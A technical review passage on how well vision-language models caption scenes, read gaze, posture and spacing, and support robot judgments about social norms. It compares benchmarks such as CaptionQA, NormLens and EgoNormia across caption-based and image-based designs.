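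A VLM's accuracy when answering from images is a poor predictor of how well it captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when the reasoner answered from their captions. The abstract, including in the version published in June 2026, mentions a gap of up to 32% between nearly identical models, but in the results a gap of that size separates GPT-5 from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which were already about 9 points apart on images. An engineer who picks a captioner by its score on ordinary image questions could therefore pick a poor one.

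The captions account for only part of the loss. The VLM answers the questions in the image condition, but Qwen2.5-72B answers them in the caption condition, so some errors may come from Qwen misreading the captions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped select the questions. GPT-5's accuracy of nearly 98% from images partly reflects that selection, which may make its loss look larger than it would on questions checked by other models.

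### Longer captions and longer instructions

A longer caption is the obvious fix for missing details. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving every VLM four instructions, asking for a very short caption, a detailed description, a very long and detailed caption, and a description organised by a list of the categories the questions covered.

Detailed descriptions averaged 317 words, compared with 21 for very short captions, and raised accuracy by an average of 33.8 points across the 25 main categories. Very long captions averaged 471 words but raised accuracy by only another 0.35 points. The detailed descriptions already contained nearly everything that this kind of request would elicit from the models.

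Listing the wanted categories lowered accuracy by an average of 10.8 points compared with the very long captions, and 23 of the 25 categories declined. Yang and colleagues found that models often copied the format of the list, filling in each heading with a few words instead of describing the scene. Caption length wasn't the problem, since the captions produced this way were the longest of all.

That average covers 24 models, many of them small, and the strongest ones coped better on embodied scenes. Compared with the plain request for detail, the list lowered GPT-5's score from 86.8 to 85.1, left Gemini 2.5 Pro's almost unchanged, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 67.3 to 70.4. Guidance also helped in Qiao and colleagues' experiments, which gave the captioner one line about what a particular question required. For the corridor, a short request to describe where each person is looking is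 probably safer than a form with dozens of headings, though a builder should test both on the captioner the robot will use.

### Details seen but not written

Yang and colleagues explain the effect of caption length by distinguishing two bottlenecks. In a verbalization bottleneck, the model has picked up a detail but not written it down, so a longer caption helps. In an information bottleneck, the model never extracted the detail, so a longer caption doesn't help. They infer a verbalization bottleneck for document structure and the text on shopping pages, where going from very short to detailed captions gained 41 to 56 points. They infer an information bottleneck for embodied scenes, where the gain was only 6 to 34 points.

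The distinction is useful, but the evidence for placing embodied scenes in the second group is weak. A category can gain little because short captions already cover it. Activity and task context, for example, was among the categories that gained least, and it had the highest average score of any embodied category under the plain request for detail. GPT-5 also answered nearly all the questions correctly when it had the image, so it could extract those details when asked about them. Its captions left them out mostly because it had no reason to mention them.

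When a caption omits a detail, an engineer can check whether the captioner failed to see it or just didn't mention it by showing it the same image and asking about that detail. Suppose a caption doesn't say where the two people in the corridor are looking. If the VLM that wrote it answers correctly when asked, a better instruction or a follow-up question should fix the problem. If it answers wrongly, the robot needs a closer picture or a better vision model.

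### Newer captioners

In January 2026, all 24 entries on CaptionQA's public leaderboard dated from November 2025. For later models, the closest equivalent is *CapProbe*, in which Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked 25,650 questions about 346 images. They divided each image into regions, including background such as walls and sky, and generated questions about every region. They gave each captioner a plain request for detail, and Qwen3-32B then answered each question from the caption or declined to answer.

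| Captioner and release date | Average caption length in tokens | Questions answered | Right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 173 | 36.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 222 | 50.5% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | 348 | 56.9% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 349 | 58.3% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 561 | 73.7% | 93.3% |

The last column hardly varies, so these captioners mislead the reasoner about equally often and differ mainly in how much they leave out. That helps a pipeline whose reasoner can send follow-up queries, because a gap in a caption is much easier to notice than a false statement.

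Caption length explains only part of the difference in coverage. The largest Qwen3.5 model left slightly fewer questions unanswered with 409 tokens than a smaller one did with 553. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may also be partly due to its role in building the test, since it wrote the region descriptions the questions are based on and many of the questions themselves.

The choice of reasoner greatly changes the scores. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions, Qwen3-32B got 68.7% of all questions right, Qwen3-8B got 43.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B got 78.2%. Huang, Yan and colleagues attribute this mainly to how readily each model declines to answer, because a model that guesses is sometimes right by luck. The three best captioners still ranked in the same order with all three reasoners. So the test can help an engineer choose between captioners, but its percentages don't carry over to a robot with a different reasoner.

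Captions of video can omit even more. In the *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* (2026), GPT-5.6 answered about 8,000 questions from video captions alone. With captions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, it answered 42.6% correctly and chose "Not Mentioned" for 53.9%. *Reviso* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer captioner, GPT-6 Astra, on the DREAM-1K benchmark, which compares video captions with reference descriptions. Its captions covered 61.8% of the reference facts, compared with 50.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Only 24.7% of what GPT-6 Astra wrote matched the reference, but some of the rest may have been true details missing from the reference.

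### What these losses mean for norms

CaptionQA's captioners had no access to the questions, which is one reason its losses don't translate directly into wrong verdicts about norms. A pipeline that prompts its captioner with what to look for, or lets its reasoner send follow-up questions, should lose less information.

The categories also don't target norms. Some come close, such as gestures and body language, the distance between objects, and whether a person is standing near a robot. But none covers whether an action would be acceptable, or the combination of gaze, posture and spacing that distinguishes a conversation from two people waiting. The closest results are from the everyday photographs, where models' captions scored 88% on the type of scene but only 52% on orientation and 45% on distance. In the corridor, a typical 2025 captioner would have described the hallway much more reliably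 than how far apart the two people stood or which way they faced.

Every question also counts equally, whereas a norm may depend on one detail. A caption can support 49 right answers out of 50 and still omit the phones. Errors can also compound. If a verdict needs three facts, and each has an independent 84% chance of coming through the caption, all three will come through only 59% of the time. But a reasoner can sometimes infer a missing fact from the others, so the loss in verdicts could be larger or smaller than the loss in facts.

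An engineer could measure it by adding norms as a fifth domain. Yang and colleagues published their code and estimate that a new domain of about 150 images and 10,000 questions takes $40 to $60 in model fees, three to four hours on one graphics processor, and about a day of an expert's time. The expert would have to list the details that matter, such as who is facing whom, what people are holding, and whether a path runs between them.

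### Training captioners to be useful

The same measure can serve as a training signal. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, reward a captioner when its caption lets a text-only model answer questions about the image or video. For a caption c, the main part of the reward is

R(c) = (1/N) Σ_k 1[L(q_k, c) = a_k]

where L is the text-only model, q_k is one of N sampled questions, a_k is its right answer, and 1[...] has the same meaning as in RAPID's reward. If the model answers three out of four questions correctly, the caption earns 0.75. The options appear in a new random order each time, so a preference for option A, say, can't bias the reward.

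RAPID used a similar reward, but its captioner saw the question before writing. In CapRL++, the captioner receives only a general instruction and has to learn which details the questions tend to cover. It could earn more reward by writing down everything, so Yang, Xing and colleagues discourage this with a length term that keeps its full value up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to zero at 3,072. They report that their small trained captioners match, and sometimes beat, much larger models such as Qwen3-VL-235B when a language model answers from the captions.

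Other teams have improved captions without using question-answering as the reward. Ji, Jin and colleagues (*Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, 2026) had a model write a checklist for each image and rewarded captions for the items they satisfied. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 80.4 to 84.2 on CaptionQA, above the 82.9 that the larger Qwen3-VL-32B scored without this training. The original 8B model scores 86.2 on the public leaderboard, so these figures are comparable only with each other. *VCap* (2026) also reports better question answering from captions, although its captioner never trained on questions. Its results compare well with those of the earlier version of CapRL. A robot builder may therefore benefit from a better general captioner before collecting any questions about norms.

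Liu, Shi and colleagues' Reviso goes further by training the captioner to select what to examine more closely. It first processes a video at a low frame rate and lists points to check, then returns to particular moments at a higher frame rate or crops the picture. Part of its reward depends on whether that list matches a reference list of important details that the first pass left unresolved. On MCTS-VCB, another video-captioning benchmark, its captions included 56.8% of the reference facts, compared with 37.7% for the original Qwen3.5-9B. In the corridor, such a captioner could detect two people standing close together and zoom in on their faces and hands before writing anything.

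All of these methods train the captioner to include details covered by their questions, checklists or reference lists, but no team built these around norms. To cover norms, a builder could ask four-option questions about visible facts, such as where the person on the left is looking, instead of asking for a verdict. These would be harder to guess correctly than a two-way verdict, and people are more likely to agree on where someone is looking than on whether a robot may pass.

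## Gaze, posture and other small bodily cues

Training a captioner to report where people are looking only works if the model can tell gaze direction from the image. If it can't, switching to an end-to-end model built from the same VLM won't help.

### Omission and interpretation

Norms about interrupting, queueing and personal space depend heavily on small bodily cues. In the corridor, gaze and body orientation help distinguish two people talking from two people waiting, and distance helps show whether they are together. A half-finished gesture, such as a hand moving towards a door handle, indicates what someone is about to do. A tense face can mean it is a bad moment to interrupt, even with a question the person would normally welcome.

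A caption can lose a cue by omission, as "two people in a hallway" does. It can also replace the cue with an interpretation, such as "two people chatting". The interpretation may be right, but the same visible facts usually allow others:

| Cue | Description | Interpretation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | "Each is looking towards the other" | "They are chatting" | One is reading a notice behind the other |
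| Body orientation | "Her shoulders face the door" | "She is leaving" | She is holding the door for someone |
| Distance | "They stand half a metre apart" | "They are together" | The corridor is crowded |
| Half-finished gesture | "His hand is rising, palm outward" | "He is waving hello" | He is telling the robot to stop |
| Facial tension | "Her brows are low and her lips pressed together" | "She is angry" | She is concentrating |

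A caption's interpretation is harder for the reasoner to question than an omission, because the caption seems complete. It also affects which norms the reasoner considers. If the caption says two people are "chatting" when one is backing away from the other, the reasoner will consider the norm against interrupting, but not the one about helping someone who wants to get away.

Interpretations are still useful because a VLM that has the whole image may recognise a conversation more reliably than a language model can infer one from a list of angles and distances. A caption can include both the observations and the interpretation, as in "They face each other a metre apart and are probably talking", so that the reasoner can check the interpretation against the evidence.

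### Whether models follow the eyes

*Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested how well VLMs can tell where a person is looking. It used 1,360 photographs of a man sitting at a table with two to four objects and looking at one of them. The models had to choose that object from a list of names. The photographs contained no other people and almost no background that could give the answer away.

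When the man held his head however he liked, the results were:

| Percentage correct | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on similar photographs | 94 | 88 | 76 |
| Gaze-LLE, a specialist gaze model | 78 | 67 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 65 | 41 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59 | 39 | 28 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 25 |

The human scores come from a pilot in which 59 people answered questions about 900 other photographs, which Zhang and colleagues consider about equally hard. They also tested 111 VLMs on these photographs, and 94 of the models did not do significantly better than guessing.

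To find out what the models were relying on, the team had the man move his head and eyes separately. He first turned his head towards one object and looked at it. Then, moving only his eyes, he looked at the other objects one by one. The photographs in such a series differ only in his eyes, so a model that uses the eyes should change its answer from one photograph to the next.

All five VLMs in the main study repeated their answers within a series more often than chance would predict. All five also did better when the head and eyes pointed at the same object, and their errors grew as the two targets moved further apart. When the head and eyes disagreed, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B chose the object in front of the man's head more often than the one he was looking at, and showed no sign in the test of using his eyes. The older GPT-4o did respond to his eyes, but gave more weight to his head.

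The small size of the eyes in the picture can't explain most of the gap between GPT-5.2 and people, because people had solved most of the pilot questions at the same resolution, 448 by 448 pixels. On a random sample of 100 photographs, GPT-5.2 scored about 39% at that size, 34% at 896 by 896 and 39% at 1024 by 1024, though a sample this small could have hidden a gain of a few points. A robot may still misread where two people are looking after it crops and enlarges their faces.

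Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models had trouble matching names to objects. Telling GPT-5.2 the order of the objects from left to right raised its score by only about 2 percentage points. The models made larger errors when the objects stood closer together, so they were not ignoring the picture.

The team's preferred explanation is the training data. In most pictures the head and eyes point roughly the same way, so a model can do well by learning only head direction. As a first test, the team trained Gaze-LLE further on their own photographs. Its accuracy on photographs held back for testing rose from 15.7% to 34.2% when the head and eyes pointed in different directions, and from 65.2% to 76.8% when the man held his head naturally.

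This suggests that suitable data can reduce the bias, but the remaining errors are large. The model got about 98% of its training photographs right, which means much of what it learned did not carry over, even to new photographs of the same three people. Gaze-LLE is also not a general VLM, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same training would help GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-VL.

Removing the caption does not by itself let a robot read gaze correctly. A VLM that mistakes head direction for gaze will carry that error into its caption or, if it judges the scene directly, into its verdict.

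How much this matters depends on how often people's heads and eyes point in different directions. Zhang and colleagues think small differences are common, because moving the eyes takes less effort than turning the head, and that large ones are rarer, but they acknowledge having no data on how often either occurs in everyday life. In the corridor, head direction will usually be enough, since people in conversation tend to turn their heads towards each other and people reading their phones tend to bend their heads down. Head direction fails when someone keeps facing a colleague but glances at the robot to signal that it can pass.

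### Newer models and easier questions

*Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, May 2026) compared newer VLMs with specialist gaze models on marking the point in an image where a person was looking and on deciding whether two people were looking at each other. The second task was scored with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true cases the model found. Half the cases were true, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.67.

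| Model | Average error in gaze direction | Looking at each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking | 22.4° | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4° | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.9° | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on each task | 14.2° | 0.93 |
| MTGS, a specialist gaze model | 11.0° | 0.90 |

The general models were much worse than the specialist at locating the target, but nearly as good at recognising mutual gaze. Wang and colleagues suggest that VLMs make up for imprecise vision with what they have learned about social situations. Head direction could also explain the result, because two people who look at each other usually turn their heads towards each other. The test did not separate head direction from eye direction, so it doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' findings.

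It may be better to ask a captioner "Are these two people looking at each other?" than "Where is the person on the left looking?" The first question is closer to what current VLMs do well, and its answer is what the robot needs in the corridor. If the robot does need the exact target, asking the model to reason first may help. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to analyse the image step by step cut its average error from 48.5° to 36.2°, and giving it worked examples cut the error to 30.7°. However, step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered its score on mutual gaze. Zhang and colleagues told their models to answer without writing out any reasoning, so their scores may understate what some of those models can do.

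The newest results, from November 2026, show a similar pattern. In *LookAnything*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 33 VLMs and a small model they had trained on about 300,000 gaze questions. When asked whether a person was making eye contact with the camera wearer, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.4%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 84.0% and the trained model 84.7%. When asked to pick what a person was looking at from a list, they scored 51.0%, 60.9% and 76.4% respectively. The general models can therefore tell whether someone is looking at the robot about as well as the trained model can, but they are worse at telling what else a person is looking at.

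The trained model has only about 2 billion parameters, so it could realistically run on a robot. Its base model, Qwen3-VL-2B, scored 39.4% on the list task. *VL4Gaze* (2025) had also reported large improvements from training VLMs on gaze questions. When Tang and colleagues left the vision encoder unchanged during training, the average score on multiple-choice questions fell from 85.2% to 77.4%. One would expect this drop if an ordinary encoder discards some of the detail about the eyes before passing its output to the language model.

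Tang and colleagues drew their test images from the same collections as their training images, which favours their model. But the model also located gaze targets more accurately than three specialist models in two collections it had not been trained on, one of them filmed in operating theatres. They also ran it on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in shopping scenes, but they report only examples from that trial and no scores.

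### Posture, gesture and spacing

The evidence on other bodily cues is older and less direct. In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how well VLMs understand the positions and movements of pedestrians around a robot. They wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 crowded scenes from recordings of robots that people had driven around a university campus. The questions covered where each pedestrian was, whether that person was in the robot's way, and whether the robot was avoiding, following or yielding to them. Each scene consisted of ten pictures covering 2.5 seconds, with numbered circles marking the pedestrians and an overhead map of their positions.

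At least five people answered the questions about each scene, and a model's score was the average share of them who gave the same answer. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 62%, Gemini 2.0 58% and GPT-4o 50%. Hand-written rules that used only the pedestrians' tracked positions scored 64%. Because people often disagreed, the highest possible score was 74%, which a model would get by always choosing the most common human answer. The average person scored 60%, so o4-mini did about as well as a typical respondent but fell 12 points short of the maximum. The rules' narrow lead over o4-mini suggests that for spacing, a tracker and simple geometry may do as well as a VLM.

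The models had particular trouble with yielding, one of the answers most relevant to norms. In 85% of the cases where GPT-4o answered that the robot was yielding to a pedestrian, no human respondent had chosen that answer. For o4-mini the figure was 57%, although it rarely gave this answer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

SocialNav-SUB covers where people are and how they move, but not their gestures or faces. Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) included both in *VideoNorms*. They collected 15-second clips from American and Chinese television shows and asked models whether a character was following or breaking a stated norm, and what evidence supported the answer. GPT-5 then scored the evidence on a five-point scale by comparing it with human-checked notes. A score of 1 or 2 meant the model had missed relevant cues, and a 3 meant it had identified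 them without explaining why they mattered.

All seven open-weight models in the main comparison scored lower on nonverbal evidence, such as gaze, gesture, distance and facial expression, than on spoken evidence. Their average nonverbal scores ranged from 1.6 to 2.6, counting only cases in which the verdict was right, so the models often reached the right verdict without identifying the bodily cues that people had listed. The notes listing those cues may also have gaps, because Gemini 2.0 Pro drafted them and people then corrected them.

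Varimalla and colleagues also gave one of the models, InternVL3.5-8B, different parts of each clip. The scores below are F1 scores, averaged over the two verdicts and multiplied by 100.

| Input to InternVL3.5-8B | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the speech | 69.4 | 42.5 |
| Video | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Both | 71.5 | 56.4 |

A transcript is like a caption that omits every visible cue, and omitting those cues hurt performance on the Chinese clips. On the American clips, the transcript alone did nearly as well as the transcript and video together, while the video alone did much worse. The team suggests that poorer transcription of Chinese speech or a greater reliance on nonverbal communication in China could explain the difference. A robot with a camera but no useful microphone has only video, so it can't use speech to make up for reading body language poorly.

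Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *V-ALPHASOCIAL*, found a similar reliance on words in a test of 956 questions about social situations in videos. GPT-4o scored 65.8% from the question alone, 78.8% with the dialogue added, and 82.1% with both dialogue and video, compared with 92.5% for people. Because video added so little, a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can read bodies. Bodily cues could still matter, since the dialogue may have conveyed some of the same facts. None of these three tests isolates half-finished gestures, so a builder who needs a robot to recognise them would have to collect examples.

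### NarraCap: body signals in a caption

If VLMs miss bodily cues, a builder can use separate software to detect them and add them to the caption. Etesam, Yalçın and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of this in *Emotional Theory of Mind*, where the task was to identify which of 26 emotions a person in a photograph was feeling. The task didn't test norms, but it depended on many of the same cues.

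The NarraCap system used CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches a picture. CLIP compared a crop of the person with more than 850 physical signals from a guide for fiction writers, such as lying curled up or exchanging knowing looks. It also compared the whole picture with 848 actions and 224 kinds of place. A template turned the best matches into a short caption, and GPT-4 chose the emotions from that text.

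| System, tested in 2023 | F1 × 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary caption, then GPT-4 | 22.3 |
| LLaVA from the image | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 with vision, from the image | 26.1 |
| NarraCap caption, then GPT-4 | 26.7 |

The half-point lead over GPT-4 with vision is too small to mean much, and newer models have long since replaced both VLMs in the table. The comparison between captions is more useful today. Captions that mentioned bodily signals scored over 4 points higher than ordinary ones with the same reasoner, GPT-4. On a sample of 387 images, captions by people scored 34.2, compared with 26.2 for NarraCap's, so better descriptions could have improved the result considerably.

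NarraCap's mistakes show how a structured caption can fail. The system described a man raising a glass at a ceremony as using an inhaler at a black-tie event. It said a woman crying in the street was in a morgue, and that a man sitting on a bench was a baby boy on a skateboard. CLIP can only rank the phrases it is given, so a template that always uses the best match produces a description even when every match is poor. A list of phrases also reflects its author's assumptions. The meaning of bodily signals varies between cultures, and Etesam and colleagues point out that a North American author wrote their list.

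When LLaVA was trained on the human captions and then wrote its own, it corrected several of these errors and its score rose to 31.1, compared with 28.3 when it was trained on the emotion labels without captions. But the caption-trained model sometimes described the wrong person, usually someone who stood out more in the picture. In norm recognition, such a model could attribute one person's raised hand to another.

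### Turning detector outputs into text

Robot builders can now replace NarraCap's phrase matching with detectors that measure gaze, pose and distance. For the corridor, the process could work as follows:

1. A person detector finds each person in the image and assigns a number.
2. A tracker estimates where each person is standing, and a pose model finds the head, shoulders and hands.
3. A gaze model estimates the direction in which each person is looking.
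4. A set of rules turns these measurements into sentences.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two people's positions and g₁ the direction of the first person's gaze, written as a vector of length one. The distance between them is |p₂ − p₁|, and the angle θ between the first person's gaze and the direction of the second person is given by

cos θ = g₁ · (p₂ − p₁) / |p₂ − p₁|

If θ is below a chosen limit, such as 20 degrees, the software writes "Person 1 is looking towards Person 2". The caption might read: "Person 1 and Person 2 stand about 1 metre apart. Person 1 is looking towards Person 2. Person 2's gaze is unclear." The engineer can check each of these sentences against a measurement, which isn't possible with a description like "chatting".

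The measurements can still be wrong. Munje and colleagues checked their tracking software, which used an ordinary camera, against accurately labelled recordings and found that its position estimates were off by 0.67 metres on average. If two people stand one metre apart and each estimate is off by that much, the measured gap could be from zero to about 2.3 metres. Errors that shift both people in the same direction partly cancel out, but the team found larger errors when something blocked the view of a person. Adding a depth camera would be sensible for any norm that depends on spacing.

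Gaze errors matter less in the corridor, where software can often distinguish looking at a phone from looking at a partner, provided the gaze model has not simply inferred gaze from the direction of the head. A phone held 30 centimetres in front of the eyes and 30 centimetres below them is 45 degrees below eye level, and the specialist model in Wang and colleagues' comparison had an average error of 11 degrees. Even that model couldn't reliably tell whether someone was looking at a face or just past it, because a face 15 centimetres wide spans only about 9 degrees at a distance of one metre.

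Errors also pass from one detector to the next. Tang and colleagues criticise older gaze models for this, because those models rely on separate software for head crops or depth maps. If the person detector misses someone, the later steps produce nothing for them, and the caption reads as though they were absent. The rules should therefore insert "gaze unclear" when a measurement fails, instead of omitting the sentence. A very low confidence threshold brings back NarraCap's problem of confident nonsense, while a very high one leaves the reasoner with little to use.

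A detector can also output an interpretation. Lin and colleagues used facial-expression software to label the emotions of characters in videos, and added the labels and machine-written captions of the frames to the prompt that generated their training examples. Without the labels and captions, the trained model's score on their test fell from 52.2% to 49.1%. They removed both together, so the result doesn't show which helped. A label such as "angry" has the same drawback as "chatting", because it leaves out the lowered brows, which might have another explanation.

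Munje and colleagues' experiment on choosing a robot's next position shows how much the accuracy of such text can matter. The VLMs received pictures marked with several possible positions, and the team counted how often they chose the one that the robot's human operator had taken. Some prompts also stated whether each pedestrian was in the way and how the robot should act towards them. Without these statements, o4-mini matched the operator 36.1% of the time. It matched 46.3% of the time with statements based on people's answers, 39.0% with statements based on its own answers, and 30.9% with random statements. The order was the same for Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. Part of the gain from people's answers came from being told how to act, a judgment that detectors of gaze, pose or distance cannot supply.

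## Which design judges norms better: the test results

Several tests have compared captions with images for norm recognition, with different results. In 2023, GPT-4 with captions beat every VLM in the comparison. In 2025, the same models mostly did better with video than with captions. In 2026, GPT-5.2 scored twice as high with written descriptions as with images. These results are compatible because the teams compared different models on scenes collected in different ways.

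### NormLens: GPT-4 with captions against the VLMs of 2023

Han and colleagues built the NormLens test around defeasible norms. Each item pairs a photograph with an action, such as reading a book, and the model decides whether the action is wrong, okay or impossible in that scene. Up to five people judged each item, and the main results cover the 934 items on which they all agreed.

The pipeline used BLIP-2 as its captioner and several language models as reasoners. The table shows each system's accuracy on items with each verdict. The average gives the three verdicts equal weight.

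| System, tested in 2023 | "Wrong" | "Okay" | "Impossible" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no caption | 30.5 | 97.4 | 1.8 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4, BLIP-2 caption | 61.5 | 73.7 | 88.9 | 74.7 |
| ChatGPT, BLIP-2 caption | 71.1 | 67.7 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Vicuna-13B, BLIP-2 caption | 18.7 | 99.1 | 8.3 | 42.1 |
| BLIP-2, from the image | 18.7 | 99.4 | 1.3 | 39.8 |
| InstructBLIP, from the image | 24.6 | 98.6 | 2.5 | 41.9 |

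A system that always gave the same verdict would average 33.3% over the three verdicts. Han and colleagues list a higher baseline, 42.5% for always answering "impossible", but that figure is the share of all items for which "impossible" is the correct verdict.

BLIP-2 was both a captioner and a judge in this experiment. GPT-4 scored 74.7% from BLIP-2's captions, but BLIP-2 scored only 39.8% when it judged the photographs itself. This gap came mainly from GPT-4's stronger reasoning, since Vicuna-13B scored only 42.1% from the same captions and GPT-3 Davinci only 36.6%.

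Much of GPT-4's lead had little to do with norms, however. Captions raised its average by 31.5 points, and the "impossible" items account for 29 of those. Han and colleagues give the example of following traffic rules while running in a park, where there are none. Recognizing such cases is useful, but it isn't a judgment about what is acceptable. On the "wrong" and "okay" items alone, GPT-4 with captions averaged 67.6% and InstructBLIP 61.6%, while always answering "okay" would give 50%. GPT-4 identified 61.5% of the wrong actions and InstructBLIP only 24.6%, but GPT-4 also rejected about a quarter of the acceptable ones, which is usually the less serious error for a robot.

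The closest NormLens comes to a matched comparison is between Vicuna-13B and LLaVA, a VLM built on that language model. Vicuna-13B scored 42.1% using captions, and LLaVA scored 34.3% using the images. Han and colleagues then trained both on examples that ChatGPT had written, which raised the scores to 55.6% and 49.7%. After training, captions helped only with recognising impossible actions, where Vicuna-13B scored 67.5% and LLaVA 21.9%. LLaVA was much better on acceptable actions, with 92.3% against 64.0%, and the two caught wrong actions about equally often (35.3% for Vicuna-13B and 34.8% for LLaVA).

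More accurate captions lowered ChatGPT's average accuracy by about 3 points. When Han and colleagues replaced BLIP-2's captions with the human-written descriptions of the same photographs, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 80.2% on wrong actions, but fell from 67.7% to 59.7% on acceptable actions and from 52.9% to 42.1% on impossible ones. They conclude that the result depends heavily on the visual step. But ChatGPT had also helped to build the test, and had kept only items that it judged wrong from a text version of the scene. It may have repeated its earlier judgments when given similar text again.

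The way the team built the test also favours captions. ChatGPT read a description of a picture, proposed an action that would be fine there, and then wrote a new context in which the same action would be wrong. Software searched 1.4 million image descriptions for the one closest to that context and retrieved its photograph. The scenes therefore began as short texts, and the detail that decided the verdict, such as driving a car, usually fit in a caption. This process would seldom produce a scene where the verdict depends on where two strangers are looking.

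### EgoNormia: the same models with captions and video

Rezaei and colleagues instead built their test, EgoNormia, from 1,077 clips of everyday life filmed by people wearing cameras. Each of its 1,853 questions offers five possible next actions for the wearer, including "none", and then five justifications. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, and the model has to weigh helping against staying safe. The right answer is to get to dry ground first. The main score counts a question as correct only if the model picks both the right action and the right justification.

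For the caption condition, Gemini 1.5 Flash described each clip, and the model under test answered from that description.

| Model, tested in 2025 | Question only | Caption | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2 | 14.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not reported | 23.9 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | not reported | 37.5 | 42.7 |
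| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1 | not reported | 53.7 |

People scored 92.4%, and always choosing the same option would score 25.3%. Three of the models scored below 25.3% with captions. One reason is that Rezaei and colleagues filtered out questions that could be guessed from their wording, so guessing that way tends to fail.

Gemini 1.5 Flash provides the cleanest comparison because it was used for every step in both designs. It scored 14.7% when it judged from its own captions and 41.7% when it judged from the video. A difference in reasoning ability between models can't explain this gap, though it could explain the one in NormLens.

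The captions still contained much of the information the models needed. With the same captions, o3-mini improved from 15.0% to 41.5%, which was higher than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored with video. DeepSeek R1, another model trained to reason at length before answering, rose from 16.1% to 36.5%. GPT-4o gained only 3.3 points, so some models used the captions much better than others. Gemini 2.0 Thinking, the only reasoning model tested with both captions and video, scored just 5.2 points higher with video. One model is weak evidence, but the result suggests that stronger reasoning can make up for some of the information a caption loses.

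Rezaei and colleagues conclude more broadly that the results prove "a fundamental limitation of language" in conveying things like spatial relations and visible emotions. Their experiment can't establish that, because all the captions came from one small 2024 model. They prompted it for scene descriptions of about 200 words covering the activity, the people's roles and emotions, and the setting, but did not mention gaze or distance. A better captioner, or one given the question, might have closed some of the gap.

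The size of the gap also depends on how the model receives the video. The scores in the table come from frame grids. With an ordinary video file, Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead over captions shrank from 14.6 points to 1.6, although Gemini 1.5 Flash kept a lead of 17.3. InternVL 2.5 did better with captions, scoring 32.7% from them and 15.1% from the grid. Its grid score was almost exactly what it scored with the question alone, so the pictures apparently didn't help. The ranking of the two designs on the same footage could therefore change with the model or the video format.

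### Picking the best action or ruling out bad ones

In another EgoNormia task, the model lists every action that would be sensible in the scene. The score is the number of actions on both the model's list and the answer key, divided by the number on at least one of them. If the model lists "wait" and "ask" but the key has "wait" and "take a detour", the score is one out of three, or 33%.

On this task, the models scored about as well or better with captions than with video. GPT-4o scored 66.0 with captions and 59.6 with video, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 64.0 and 61.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61.2 and 59.3. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had gained a lot from video on the main task, scored 54.2 with captions and 54.4 with video. GPT-4o's 66.0 was the best score of any model under any condition, but people scored 85.1.

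This matters for a robot because the task is closer to norm recognition than the main task is. A robot usually has a plan already and needs to know whether it would be acceptable, not which of five acceptable-sounding actions is best. A plausible explanation is that ruling out bad actions mostly requires knowing the general situation, such as the place and the activity, which captions tend to include, while choosing between two reasonable actions more often depends on a detail.

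The corridor case doesn't fully fit either group, though, because the question is whether one action is acceptable but the answer depends on a detail. GPT-4o also scored 55.9 from the question alone, so much of this task can be guessed. The result is a good reason to test captions on a robot's own yes-or-no questions before rejecting captioning, but not to expect captions to capture gaze.

### Later scores and a disputed answer key

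The models tested on EgoNormia with both designs are now old. In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 543 EgoNormia questions, all from clips in which someone other than the camera wearer was doing something. It chose the right action 66.9% of the time, compared with 56.7% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had scored 45.1% for actions on the full test, so the selected questions may be easier, or the team's prompts may have helped. Either way, the 66.9% isn't directly comparable with the 58.9% that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored for actions in 2025.

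Jung and colleagues then replaced the "none" option with something that another person in the clip was doing. Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 32.4% and chose the new option more than half the time, while GPT-4o dropped only to 42.4%. Using an action from an unrelated clip had little effect, so the extra choice alone does not explain the drops.

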